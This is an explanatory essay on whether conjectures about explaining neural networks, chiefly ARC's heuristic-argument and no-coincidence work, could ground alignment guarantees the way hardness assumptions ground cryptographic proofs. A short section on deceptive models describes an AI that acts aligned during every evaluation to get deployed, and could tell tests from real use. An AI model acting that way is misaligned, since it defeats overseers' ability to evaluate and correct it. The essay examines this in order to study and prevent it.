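# Conjectures about explaining neural networks as a basis for alignment guarantees

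## What a cryptographic proof assumes, and the complexity theory needed here

Cryptographers can prove that an encryption scheme is secure, provided that some mathematical problem is as hard as it looks. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, has no proofs of this kind. A system such as a chatbot is a neural network, a very long calculation that depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. An automatic training process sets the weights, and nobody can yet work out from them why the network behaves as it does. The closest counterpart in alignment to a cryptographic assumption is a family of conjectures that surprising behaviour of a circuit or a neural network always has an explanation short enough to write down and precise enough for a machine to check. The main ones come from the Alignment Research Center (ARC),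 a non-profit.

### How a security proof works

A security proof starts from a definition of a break. Naor (2003), in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, says that such a definition must specify the attacker's access to the system and the event that counts as failure. For digital signatures, the usual definition lets the attacker request signatures on messages of its choice. The scheme fails if the attacker then produces a valid signature on any message the owner never signed.

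The next component is an assumption that some computing task is hard. The standard example is factoring. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes p and q almost instantly, but recovering them from the product N seems to take impractically long. Naor states the assumption with three parameters: if N is the product of two random n-bit primes, no algorithm that runs for at most t steps finds p and q with probability greater than ε. Complexity theory has no method for proving this, so it remains a belief. A few schemes need no such assumption, including the one-time pad, which uses up a secret random key as long as the message, but almost everything else in cryptography needs at least one.

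The two are joined by a reduction, a proof that any way of breaking one thing can be turned into a way of breaking another. Rabin (1979), in *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization*, gave an early example simple enough to follow in full. In its simplest version, the public key is N and the private key is the pair of primes p and q. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it, divides by N and keeps the remainder. The receiver can easily take square roots with respect to each prime separately, then combine the results. This gives four candidates, so the sender has to mark the message to show which is right.

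Anyone who has a program that breaks the scheme, by taking N and an encrypted message and returning a square root, can use it to factor N. Suppose N is 77 and the program's owner doesn't know that it is 7 × 11. The owner picks a random number, say 10, squares it to get 100, and gives the program the remainder modulo 77, which is 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 23, namely 10, 67, 32 and 45, and the program's input is the same whichever one the owner picked. If the program returns 10, or 67, which is 77 − 10, the attempt fails and the owner tries another number. If it returns 45, the difference 45 − 10 is 35, and the greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7. The answer 32 leads to 11 in the same way. Katz explains the general reason in *Introduction to Cryptography*. When x and y have the same square modulo N, the product (x − y)(x + y) is a multiple of N, and if neither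 factor is a multiple of N by itself, each must be divisible by one of the two primes.

Each attempt succeeds half the time, so reading these messages takes at least about half as much computation as factoring N. Rabin also proved the stronger result that a program that decodes only one message in 1,000 would still yield the factors, after about 2,000 runs on average. The conclusion has the form that Naor gives for security proofs in general, that either the scheme is secure or the assumption is false. Anyone who can factor can break RSA, the older and much more widely used scheme, but nobody has proved the converse, so RSA needs an assumption of its own.

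A security proof covers only the attacks included in its definition of security. Rabin's theorem concerns an attacker who sees N and some encrypted messages. If the attacker can also have the key's owner decrypt numbers of the attacker's choice, the attacker can use the reduction to factor N, with the owner unwittingly taking the place of the decryption program. Rabin considered a similar danger for signatures and had the signer attach a random string to every message before signing. Plain squaring also lets an eavesdropper who suspects that the message is one of two words encrypt both and compare the results with the encrypted message, which the theorem does not rule out.

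The guarantee is also only as good as the assumption it rests on, as Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) put it in *Cryptographic Assumptions*. This is a current concern because in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. Factoring at the sizes in common use appears to remain hard. The findings did not break RSA-2048, whose public keys contain a 617-digit N, according to a Financial Times report cited in bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). An engineer did factor a 270-digit number with an AI model's help in September 2026, but Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) attributes this to coordinated computing power, not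 a new algorithm. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that confidence should come from a system's record of withstanding scrutiny, which a new assumption does not yet have.

### Deceptive models

A deceptive model behaves well in training because doing so serves a different aim, which it would pursue in other circumstances. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes one route to deception, in which an AI that wanted above all to be deployed widely would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation. Proving that a trained model has no deceptive aim requires a formal definition of deception, and alignment researchers have not agreed on one. The informal definition uses the words "because", "aim" and "would", and it is unclear what these should mean in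 a statement about weights. Searching for a bad component does not avoid the need for a definition. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out that a single neuron cannot be deceptive, because deception lies in how the components interact.

The assumption and the reduction are missing too. Rabin's argument works because a successful attacker has to produce a square root, which is what the factoring procedure needs. A deceptive model that passes its tests produces only the good behaviour that an honest model would. Nobody has identified a hard problem that a deceptive model must solve to pass, so no known assumption implies that a well-behaved model is free of deceptive aims. More tests of the same kind cannot rule out such aims if the model can tell tests from ordinary use. A proof would have to draw on the network's internals, so it would need an assumption about what they can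 show.

### Circuits, certificates and verifiers

The conjectures that might supply such an assumption come from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They concern circuits, which are fixed networks of simple logic gates that turn input bits into output bits. For example, a NOT gate and an AND gate can form a circuit that outputs 1 exactly when its first input bit is 1 and its second is 0. A large enough circuit can perform any computation that a computer can perform on inputs of a fixed length in a fixed time, including running a neural network.

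An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Theorists call such algorithms "efficient", which is a crude but convenient definition. Schoolbook multiplication is efficient in this sense because multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² single-digit multiplications. Testing a circuit on every possible input does not run in polynomial time, because a circuit with n input bits has 2ⁿ possible inputs. For n = 300, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

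NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose yes-answers have short certificates, which are strings of polynomial length that an efficient algorithm can check. Whether a circuit outputs 1 on at least one input is a question in NP, because any such input is a certificate. coNP is the class of questions whose no-answers have short certificates. It includes the question of whether a circuit outputs 1 on every input, since a single input that gives 0 certifies a no. Some questions belong to both classes. One is whether a number N has a factor between 1 and k, where such a factor certifies a yes and the complete list of N's prime factors certifies a no. This example also shows that a short certificate can be extremely hard to find.

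Safety claims tend to have the same form as coNP statements. A single bad input refutes the claim that a network never behaves in a certain way, but it is much less obvious what short proof could confirm it. Sometimes there is one. For example, a circuit that computes a × b and b × a and outputs 1 if they agree will always output 1, because multiplication is commutative. If NP equaled coNP, every circuit that always outputs 1 would have a proof of this of polynomial length, even if it seemed to output 1 on each of its 2ⁿ possible n-bit inputs by coincidence.

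Most theorists believe that NP ≠ coNP. Goldreich's *On Cryptographic Assumptions* lists it among the standard assumptions of complexity theory, along with the better-known P ≠ NP, where P is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. One reason for the belief is that NP = coNP would require a single proof system in which every true statement of the "always outputs 1" kind has a short proof, and logicians have shown that several natural systems lack this property. In resolution, a simple system related to the methods of many automatic solvers, every proof that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole among n holes is exponentially long. Nobody has ruled out all stronger systems, so NP ≠ coNP remains unproved.

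A verifier is an efficient algorithm that reads an object and an advice string π, which points out structure in the object, and then accepts or rejects. To check whether a circuit ever outputs 1, for example, the verifier takes the circuit as the object and an input as π, runs the circuit on π, and accepts if the result is 1. A useful verifier must be complete and sound. Completeness means that every object with the property being checked has some advice string that the verifier accepts. A verifier that accepts everything is complete, so soundness is also needed to limit which objects without the property it may accept.

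For ordinary mathematical proofs, soundness is absolute, meaning that no advice can make the verifier accept an object that lacks the property. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* and the related conjectures about networks require only that, for almost all random objects, no advice makes the verifier accept. They use this weaker requirement because a verifier with completeness and absolute soundness for "this circuit always outputs 1" would imply that NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. As a result, an accepted π is strong evidence for the property but not a proof of it.

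The relaxed version combines a worst-case claim, which concerns every object of some kind, with an average-case claim, which concerns randomly chosen ones. Cryptographers keep the two separate. "No efficient algorithm factors every number" is a worst-case claim, and it is of little use for encryption because it could be true even if nearly all numbers were easy to factor. Cryptographers need the average-case claim that no efficient algorithm factors more than a tiny share of random products of two large primes. Rabin worried that if even one per cent of signatures were easy to forge, a thief could search by computer for a payment instruction among them. In the relaxed version, completeness is a worst-case requirement because it covers every object with the property, but soundness is an average-case one, so a verifier can satisfy it and still accept a specially built object that lacks the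 property.

### Falsifiable assumptions and ARC's proposal

Because nobody can prove hardness assumptions, it matters whether people could discover that one is false. In 2003 Naor proposed calling an assumption falsifiable if a challenger can efficiently check that someone has broken it. The challenger publishes a random puzzle. If the assumption is false, somebody can solve the puzzle, and the solution demonstrates a way to break the assumption. For factoring, the puzzle is essentially a large number N, and anyone can check a claimed answer by multiplying. (Naor's actual puzzle lets the solver choose from a large batch of numbers, because a method that factors only a small share of them may already refute the assumption.) Naor grades assumptions by how much computation the check takes, and in the weakest grade the challenger may have to run the solver's own program. Some assumptions don't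 meet even the weakest grade. An example is the "knowledge of exponent" assumption, which is that for every program that outputs a certain kind of number pair, there is a second program that also outputs the secret exponent behind the pair. Refuting it would require showing that some program has no such second program, and there is no evident test for that. *Separating Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments From All Falsifiable Assumptions* (Gentry and Wichs, 2011) later gave a simpler definition in the same spirit, under which an assumption is falsifiable if it amounts to a game in which an efficient challenger can tell whether the adversary has won.

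The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes to assume that surprising behaviour always has an explanation, meaning a formal advice string that accounts for it. The string may be as large as the network, and ARC's *Competing with sampling* allows that it may be just as unreadable to people. In the no-coincidence conjecture, ARC tries to state this assumption precisely for one kind of circuit. Christiano thinks the general assumption is very likely true, but gives less than even odds that finding explanations for real networks is tractable. If the assumption is true and finding explanations is tractable, ARC hopes to use a network's explanation to predict its behaviour in untested circumstances, and to base guarantees on those predictions.

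## Heuristic arguments: explanations that presume independence

ARC assumes that surprising behaviour always has an explanation, but this has no definite meaning until somebody defines "explanation". A short proof would qualify, though ARC doubts that most facts about large networks have one. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose a weaker standard that mathematicians already use informally. To estimate how often two things happen together, mathematicians often multiply their separate probabilities, then revise the answer if someone finds a connection. The paper calls this the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a reason to link them. A heuristic argument falls short of a proof but gives a checkable reason to expect a mathematical fact to hold. In the heuristic arguments that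 ARC studies, the presumption of independence is the only step that isn't strictly valid. The paper credits the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the idea in much the same form in 2012.

### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A heuristic argument gives an estimate of how many pairs there are below a million. By the prime number theorem, about one in every ln x numbers near x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, ln x is about 13.8, so roughly one number in 14 is prime. Nobody knows how to calculate the chance that x and x + 2 are both prime, so the argument treats the two events as independent and multiplies their chances, which gives 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x below a million gives about 6,250 pairs.

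This estimate ignores obvious connections between x and x + 2. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if x is prime then x + 2 is odd too, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a number picked at random and doubles the estimate to about 12,500. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, but x and x + 2 both avoid it only if x leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, which has probability 1/3. That multiplies the estimate by 3/4, giving about 9,370. The same reasoning for 5 gives 8,780, and including all the larger primes gives about 8,250, compared with the true number of 8,169.

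The same argument implies that there are infinitely many twin primes, because the expected number grows without limit. The results proved so far are much weaker. In September 2026 an OpenAI model proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186, down from 246 a week earlier, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！北大数学07级苏炜杰：很震撼* (2026).

Heuristic arguments can also be completely wrong. The uncorrected method, applied to x and x + 1, again predicts about 6,250 pairs of primes below a million and, with probability 1, infinitely many overall. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The calculated probability took account of chance but not of the possibility that the method had missed a connection between the two numbers.

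Sometimes the overlooked connection is much harder to find. When Christiano and colleagues apply the method to the equation a³ + b³ = c³, it predicts about three solutions in positive whole numbers up to a million and infinitely many in total, but there are none. A complicated formula would turn any solution into larger ones, and mathematicians showed centuries ago that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there can't be any large ones. For a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, the method also predicts infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly. Euler conjectured in 1769 that there were none, but in 1988 the heuristic turned out to be right. The smallest solution has d = 422,481.

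ARC is betting that whenever a heuristic estimate fails badly, a further argument would have corrected it. This is close to the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics have reasons. For example, Chebyshev noticed in 1853 that primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4 slightly more often than remainder 1. The heuristic explanation, which took decades to appear, is that primes and their powers together should be split evenly between the two remainders. The squares of odd primes all leave remainder 1, so the primes themselves have to leave remainder 3 more often. Christiano and colleagues sampled from a list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory and guessed that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for over 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure seriously, since without a formal definition of a heuristic argument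 it is hard to tell how easily one could find equally convincing arguments for false statements.

### Heuristic estimators

A heuristic estimator is meant to provide that definition. It is an efficient algorithm that takes the definition of a quantity X and a set of heuristic arguments π, and outputs an estimate of X, written G(X | π) in ARC's later papers. If X is the number of twin primes below a million and π contains only the prime number theorem, G(X | π) should be about 6,250. Adding the argument about odd numbers to π should raise it to about 12,500. For a yes-or-no claim, X is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so the estimate is a probability.

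ARC describes an estimator as a generalised proof verifier. Both assess the arguments they are given and do not search for their own. Unlike a verifier, which gives no answer until it receives a valid proof, an estimator always gives a best guess. It also has to combine arguments that support different conclusions, which a verifier never needs to do because one valid proof is enough.

The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have:

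- If X is just a constant c, then G(X | π) = c.
- Estimates are linear, so G(aX + bY | π) = aG(X | π) + bG(Y | π) for any constants a and b.
- The estimator respects proofs. Anyone with a proof that X ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever else π contains.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
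- If nothing in π links X and Y, then G(XY | π) = G(X | π) × G(Y | π).

The fourth and sixth are informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "links". The list still excludes some natural candidates. One example is an estimator that accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and always guesses the midpoint. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. The midpoint estimator then gives 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these products equals 1 and the others equal 0, so they add up to 1, but the estimates add up to 2.

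### Mean, covariance and cumulant propagation

ARC's concrete methods work through a circuit gate by gate. The simplest, mean propagation, estimates how often each gate outputs 1 on random inputs, presuming that the gate's two inputs are independent. For example, if each input of an AND gate is 1 half the time, the estimate for the gate is 1/4.

This goes wrong when two gates share an input. The circuit below, which has three random input bits, gives the same figures as an example in the 2022 paper. (XOR outputs 1 when its two inputs differ.)

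| Gate | Mean propagation | True frequency of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| u = z₁ OR z₂ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| v = z₂ OR z₃ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| w = z₁ XOR z₃ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| g = u AND w | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| h = v AND w | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| output = g XOR h | 30/64 | 16/64 |

The estimates are right for every gate except the last. Because g and h both depend on w, they are both 1 with probability 16/64, not the 3/8 × 3/8 = 9/64 that independence would give. A heuristic argument only has to supply the figure 16/64 to correct the output. The chance that exactly one of g and h is 1 is then 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 16/64 = 1/4.

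For calculations with ordinary numbers, the corresponding correction is the covariance, which is the average of XY minus the product of the separate averages. Covariance propagation tracks a mean for every value and a covariance for every pair of values. For example, a network might take two inputs, z₁ and z₂, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. One neuron computes z₁ + z₂, the other computes 1 + z₂, and the output is their product. The neurons have means 0 and 1, so mean propagation estimates the average output as 0 × 1 = 0. But both neurons depend on z₂, which gives them a covariance of 1. Covariance propagation adds this to the product of the means and gets 0 + 1 = 1, the exact average.

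Tracking the covariances between pairs of values is not always enough. Let p = z₁z₂, and let a circuit multiply p by z₁ and then multiply the result by z₂. The output is (z₁z₂)², which averages 1, but covariance propagation estimates this average as 0. Any two of p, z₁ and z₂ have covariance 0, and the method treats groups of values as if they jointly followed a bell curve, in which case the product of three values with mean 0 would average 0.

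What it misses is a three-way relation, which the third cumulant measures. The cumulant κ(X, Y, Z) is the part of the average of XYZ that the means and covariances don't account for:

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X]

Here E is the average. For p, z₁ and z₂, all the terms after the first are 0, so the cumulant is 1, and including it corrects the estimate. Means and covariances are the first and second cumulants, and higher cumulants describe relations among four or more values. Cumulant propagation tracks as many cumulants as the available compute allows and sets the rest to zero. This extends the presumption of independence to larger groups by assuming no k-way relation exists until someone points one out.

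A circuit with n gates has about n² pairs and n³ triples, so tracking them all soon takes too much computation. The argument π is a list of the cumulants worth tracking. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that this method beats random sampling on wide networks with random weights.

As a general estimator, cumulant propagation has every property on the list except respect for proofs. For example, suppose that X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, that the covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9, and that π leaves out the pair X and Z. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is −1.2 plus twice the missing covariance. Cumulant propagation sets that covariance to 0 and estimates the average as −1.2, although it is trivial to prove that the average of a square can't be negative. A better default would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because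 X and Z are both strongly correlated with Y. This gives a sensible estimate of 0.42.

For covariances, an algorithm can find such defaults in polynomial time. For higher cumulants, Christiano and colleagues know of no way to avoid negative estimates for squares without an exponential slowdown. They also reject replacing negative estimates with zero, because this discards everything the calculation had found and a simple version of it breaks linearity.

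The paper therefore leaves its main problem open. Its authors knew of no estimator with all six properties, and those properties might not be sufficient. They ultimately want an estimator that accepts formal versions of convincing arguments but not spurious ones. For instance, it should be possible to write the twin prime argument so that no further arguments, however misleading, could change the estimate much.

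### Misleading selections of true arguments

Valid arguments can make an estimate worse, which is a problem for that last aim. Suppose a sum has 1,000 terms, each +1 or −1 with no visible pattern, and the true total is 0. With no arguments, the estimate is 0. If someone supplies correct calculations of only the 500 terms that equal +1, the estimate rises to 500. Every argument in π is a proof, but the estimator has no information about how anyone chose them.

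Letting an opponent reply does not always help. Suppose a sum has 900 terms, of which 300 are 2 and 600 are −1, so the total is 0. One side reveals a 2, the other reveals a −1, and each exchange raises the estimate by 1. After 300 exchanges the estimate is 300. Revealing the remaining terms would bring it back to 0, but Christiano and colleagues construct infinite sums for which the debate drives the estimate to infinity although the true sum is finite. Proved bounds don't solve the problem either. In another of their examples, the quantity provably lies between −1 and 1, and further arguments can swing the estimate between those bounds forever.

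They think only badly behaved quantities have this problem, but this is a hope, and they accept that the whole project would be in doubt if ordinary quantities had it too. For now, anyone who relies on an estimate has to know something about where the arguments came from, which isn't necessary with a proof.

### Predictable errors

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) looked for a further requirement that might single out a good estimator. They proposed that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In probability theory, the law of iterated expectations implies that a rational person's best guess of what they will believe after learning more is what they believe now. If they expected to revise upwards, they should already have done so.

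The paper's running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no further information each digit averages 4.5, so the estimate for all twenty is 90. A proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5 raises it to 90.5, and proofs for all twenty digits bring it to the exact answer, 78. The requirement, which the paper calls iterated estimation, is that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

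where Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a smaller set contained in it. If the estimator has not yet seen the proof about √101, its estimate of what it would output after seeing that proof must still be 90. A related requirement, error orthogonality, is that estimates of other quantities based on arguments in Π should not help to predict the error in G(Y | Π) either.

A programmer could cheat to meet the first requirement by having the estimator recognise expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and return G(Y | Π′) in response. The requirements also give little help in designing an estimator, because even the simplest equation that follows from them contains the estimator's own code.

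The paper therefore tries a more concrete version, in which errors must average out over a specified collection of problems, but finds difficulties in both of its test cases. For the average product of several correlated bell-curve variables, computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. The other test case is the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products like the determinant but without the minus signs. An estimator fitted by linear regression has errors that average out as required, but it sometimes gives a negative permanent for a matrix of positive numbers. A more natural estimator avoids this but is less accurate. The authors conclude that this approach is unlikely to succeed.

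### Why ARC does not ask for proofs

Mathematicians settled long ago what counts as a formal proof, and nobody can mislead a sound verifier by choosing which valid proofs to show it. ARC still prefers heuristic arguments because they are much easier to find. A heuristic estimate accounts for the connections people have noticed so far, whereas a proof must rule out every other connection that might exist.

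SHA-256, a function widely used in cryptography, turns any input into 256 bits. If every output bit is treated as a coin toss, each of the 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit inputs has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of giving all zeros, and the presumption of independence gives a probability of about 63% that at least one does. It is hard to imagine a proof that none does, except by trying them all. Christiano and colleagues suspect that proofs are usually this hard to find, and that mathematicians are good at proving things partly because they avoid subjects where proofs are scarce. In another of their examples, 15 frictionless billiard balls start in the left half of a table, and treating the balls as independent quickly gives each one about an even chance of being in either half. Proving such an estimate for a large enough system would involve showing that the particles never form something like life.

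A proof can also fail to explain anything. You can prove that a circuit with n input bits always outputs 1 by running it on all 2ⁿ inputs, but each output then seems to be 1 by coincidence. The 2022 paper suggests, only as a first approximation, scoring an explanation by the logarithm of how likely the fact looks given the explanation, minus the explanation's length.

### Compact proofs about small networks

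In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested how much they could prove about a network's performance. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, to output the largest of K numbers, a task called Max-of-K. They then reverse-engineered the weights and used what they learned to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy.

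*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as using a program that takes the weights and an explanation of how the network works, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A good proof is compact (the program runs quickly) and gives a tight bound (close to the true accuracy), but these goals conflict. Running the network on every possible input gives a perfectly tight bound, but takes about 16.8 million runs if each input consists of four values with 64 possibilities each. A shorter proof has to cover many inputs together, and leaving out differences between them loosens the bound.

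Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and applied them to networks trained from 151 random starting points, with four values of K. Shorter proofs seemed to both require and provide more understanding of the network. More faithful accounts of the mechanism also gave tighter bounds. This supports using proof length and tightness together to measure how good an explanation is, at least for networks as simple as these.

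The main obstacle was "compounding structureless errors". An explanation might describe a table of weights as a simple pattern plus small leftovers with no pattern. A proof can't assume that the leftovers cancel out, so it has to allow for the worst case unless it checks them in detail. With 100 leftovers of size 1, the worst-case total is 100, but if their signs were random the total would typically be about 10. Later steps of the calculation can magnify this overestimate until the bound is worthless. A heuristic argument would instead presume that the leftovers are independent, so the result is some evidence for ARC's view that proof is too strict a standard. It is not evidence that the presumption would be safe in a network whose leftovers contain a hidden pattern.

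Later work has extended compact proofs to somewhat harder tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) obtained bounds for networks that combine permutations of four or five objects, and used the proofs to argue that earlier explanations of these networks were incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied networks that add numbers as on a clock face. These networks are a standard test case, but earlier researchers had left one layer unexplained or described it only by listing its output for every input.

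In all of this work, people wrote the proofs by hand, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main barrier to proofs about larger models. It proposes instead to build proofs from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network trained to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features at a time. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove more limited statements about a transformer's attention, the part that determines which earlier words the model draws on. Their proofs hold only for small changes to a single input. None of these papers comes close to a proof about a whole chatbot.

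### Can one system combine logic and statistics?

A mathematician who spent about three months at ARC on a work trial concluded that the whole idea was a mistake. He thought ARC was promising a single language for proofs and statistical estimates, and that the twin prime example gave no reason to think one exists. Simple statistical models often work well, in number theory and elsewhere, but he argued that this does not make them part of logic. In his view, there is also no preferred presumption of independence. The claim that two parts of a circuit behave independently is itself mathematical and has to be justified for that kind of circuit. He also sketched an argument that, under some assumptions, adding heuristic arguments to logic would only give ordinary logic with extra axioms.

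He later withdrew part of this criticism because he decided he had missed the role of the no-coincidence principle. If every surprising behaviour of a circuit has a reason that someone could find in its code, some of the reasons will be small proofs, as for the circuit that compares a × b with b × a. Others will be statistical. For example, a circuit's outputs may contain more 1s than 0s because its last layer has more OR gates than AND gates. On random inputs, an OR gate outputs 1 three quarters of the time and an AND gate one quarter of the time. A full account of a realistic circuit would need both kinds of reason, often in the same argument, so finding the right language for them is a real problem after all. He still doesn't expect heuristic arguments to help where cryptography hides the reason. He would also rather see ARC study particular systems than look for a universal method.

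This defence depends on the no-coincidence principle, and it doesn't answer the complaint that independence needs a separate justification in each case. Only a general estimator could answer that complaint, and no one has found one. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Neyman's doctoral thesis, continued the search for an estimator for Boolean circuits but did not arrive at a general framework. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center still had no clear definition of the "mechanistic" estimates it wanted, and no non-trivial example in which its researchers fully understood how to turn a network's structure into advice for an estimator. In its overview, the center calls continued failure to find such examples a huge red flag.

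## The no-coincidence conjecture for reversible circuits

Gowers's principle is that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. He was trying to explain why mathematicians are often confident of statements that nobody has proved, such as that each of the ten digits makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π in the long run. Nobody knows of any reason for one digit to be more common than another. If 3 made up 11% of the digits, the first million would contain about 110,000 threes, rather than the 100,000 (give or take about 300) expected by chance. Gowers thinks the cause of such a bias would probably have shown up in those first million digits.

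The reason can be a heuristic argument instead of a proof. The principle differs from ordinary induction. If 11% of the first million digits were threes, induction would lead you to expect the same of the next million. Gowers's principle implies only that the excess has a reason, which may or may not make it continue. If the excess continued forever for no reason, the inductive prediction would be right and the principle would be false.

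Chebyshev's bias, the tendency of primes that leave remainder 3 on division by 4 to outnumber those that leave remainder 1, looks like a coincidence but has a known explanation involving the squares of primes. Up to 100, 13 primes leave remainder 3 and 11 leave remainder 1, and the primes with remainder 1 first take the lead at 26,861. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the lead changes infinitely often, so the bias concerns how often remainder 3 is ahead. In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated that it is ahead for 99.59% of the number line, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their calculation relied on two assumptions about the zeros of certain functions that encode how primes are spread among the remainders. The generalised Riemann hypothesis is that the zeros lie on a particular line, and the linear independence hypothesis is that their heights on that line satisfy no linear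 equation with whole-number coefficients.

When the Alignment Research Center used this example in 2025, the bias had been proved only under strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. The generalised Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem, with a proof that Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's AI model Claude and announced in November 2026. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof checker Lean accepted all 175,187 files. Linear independence remains unproved, and Mehdi-Nezhad and Rahimi (2026), in *The centre of mass of the primes*, still assume it when they extend the 99.59% figure to a related comparison of the two kinds of prime. But Hayani (2025), in *Chebyshev's bias without linear independence*, had already derived a version of the bias from the generalised Riemann hypothesis alone, so that version now has a complete proof. In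 it, each prime p counts for 1/√p instead of 1, and remainder 3 is ahead except on a share of the number line that shrinks to zero.

### The statement

ARC's researchers found that some colleagues shared the intuition behind Gowers's principle and others did not. A claim this vague is hard to argue about, so in 2023 they formulated a precise version for reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone and different inputs therefore always give different outputs. They published it in February 2025 as the computational no-coincidence conjecture. From here on, π again means an advice string, not the number.

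Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which reads C and an advice string π, such that:

- for every C with property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C that makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no π makes V accept.

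A single V has to work for circuits of every size. ARC suspects that π never needs to be much longer than a description of C.

ARC suggests defining a random circuit as one with 3n wires and n² layers. In each layer, the wires are randomly assigned to n gates, each with three inputs and three outputs. Each gate computes a function picked at random from the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions of three bits. ARC doubts that these details matter much as long as the circuit is deep enough to mix its inputs thoroughly.

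The simplest circuit with property P flips every bit, so an input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n ones. In a slightly subtler case, one of the last n input bits never mixes with any other bit, gets flipped an odd number of times, and comes out among the last n output bits. That output bit is 1 whenever the input ends in n zeros. Here π can list the bit's position after each layer, and V can check the list gate by gate.

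ARC hopes for a formal language in which π could describe every kind of structure that leads to property P. V would then be a simple variant of the heuristic estimator. Without π, the presumption of independence makes property P seem extremely unlikely, so π has to contain information that makes it plausible. The conjecture is slightly weaker than this hope, because it does not require π to have any natural meaning.

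The conjecture matters to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) because a trained network also does something very surprising when it predicts its training data far better than a random network could. ARC has said that if the conjecture is false, it may come to doubt that networks have explanations, and may change its research direction. ARC had stopped working directly on the conjecture by the time it published it. ARC's Michael Winer wrote in June 2026 that much of what ARC now considers central grew out of the matching sampling principle, a later conjecture about estimating a network's behaviour from its internals.

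### How surprising property P is

Suppose that a random reversible circuit behaves like a random shuffle of its 2³ⁿ possible inputs. Of these, 2²ⁿ end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. About 2ⁿ of them should therefore do so. If they are independent, the chance that none does is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

Whether any circuit could have property P by chance depends on how many circuits there are. The table shows this calculation for ARC's random circuits at two sizes.

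| | n = 10 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs ending in n zeros | 2^20 | 2^40 |
| Expected number whose output also ends in n zeros | 2^10 | 2^20 |
| Chance that there are none | 2^−1,477 | 2^−1,513,000 |
| Number of circuits | more than 2^20,000 | at most about 2^231,000 |
| Expected number with property P by luck | more than 2^18,500 | less than 2^−1,280,000 |

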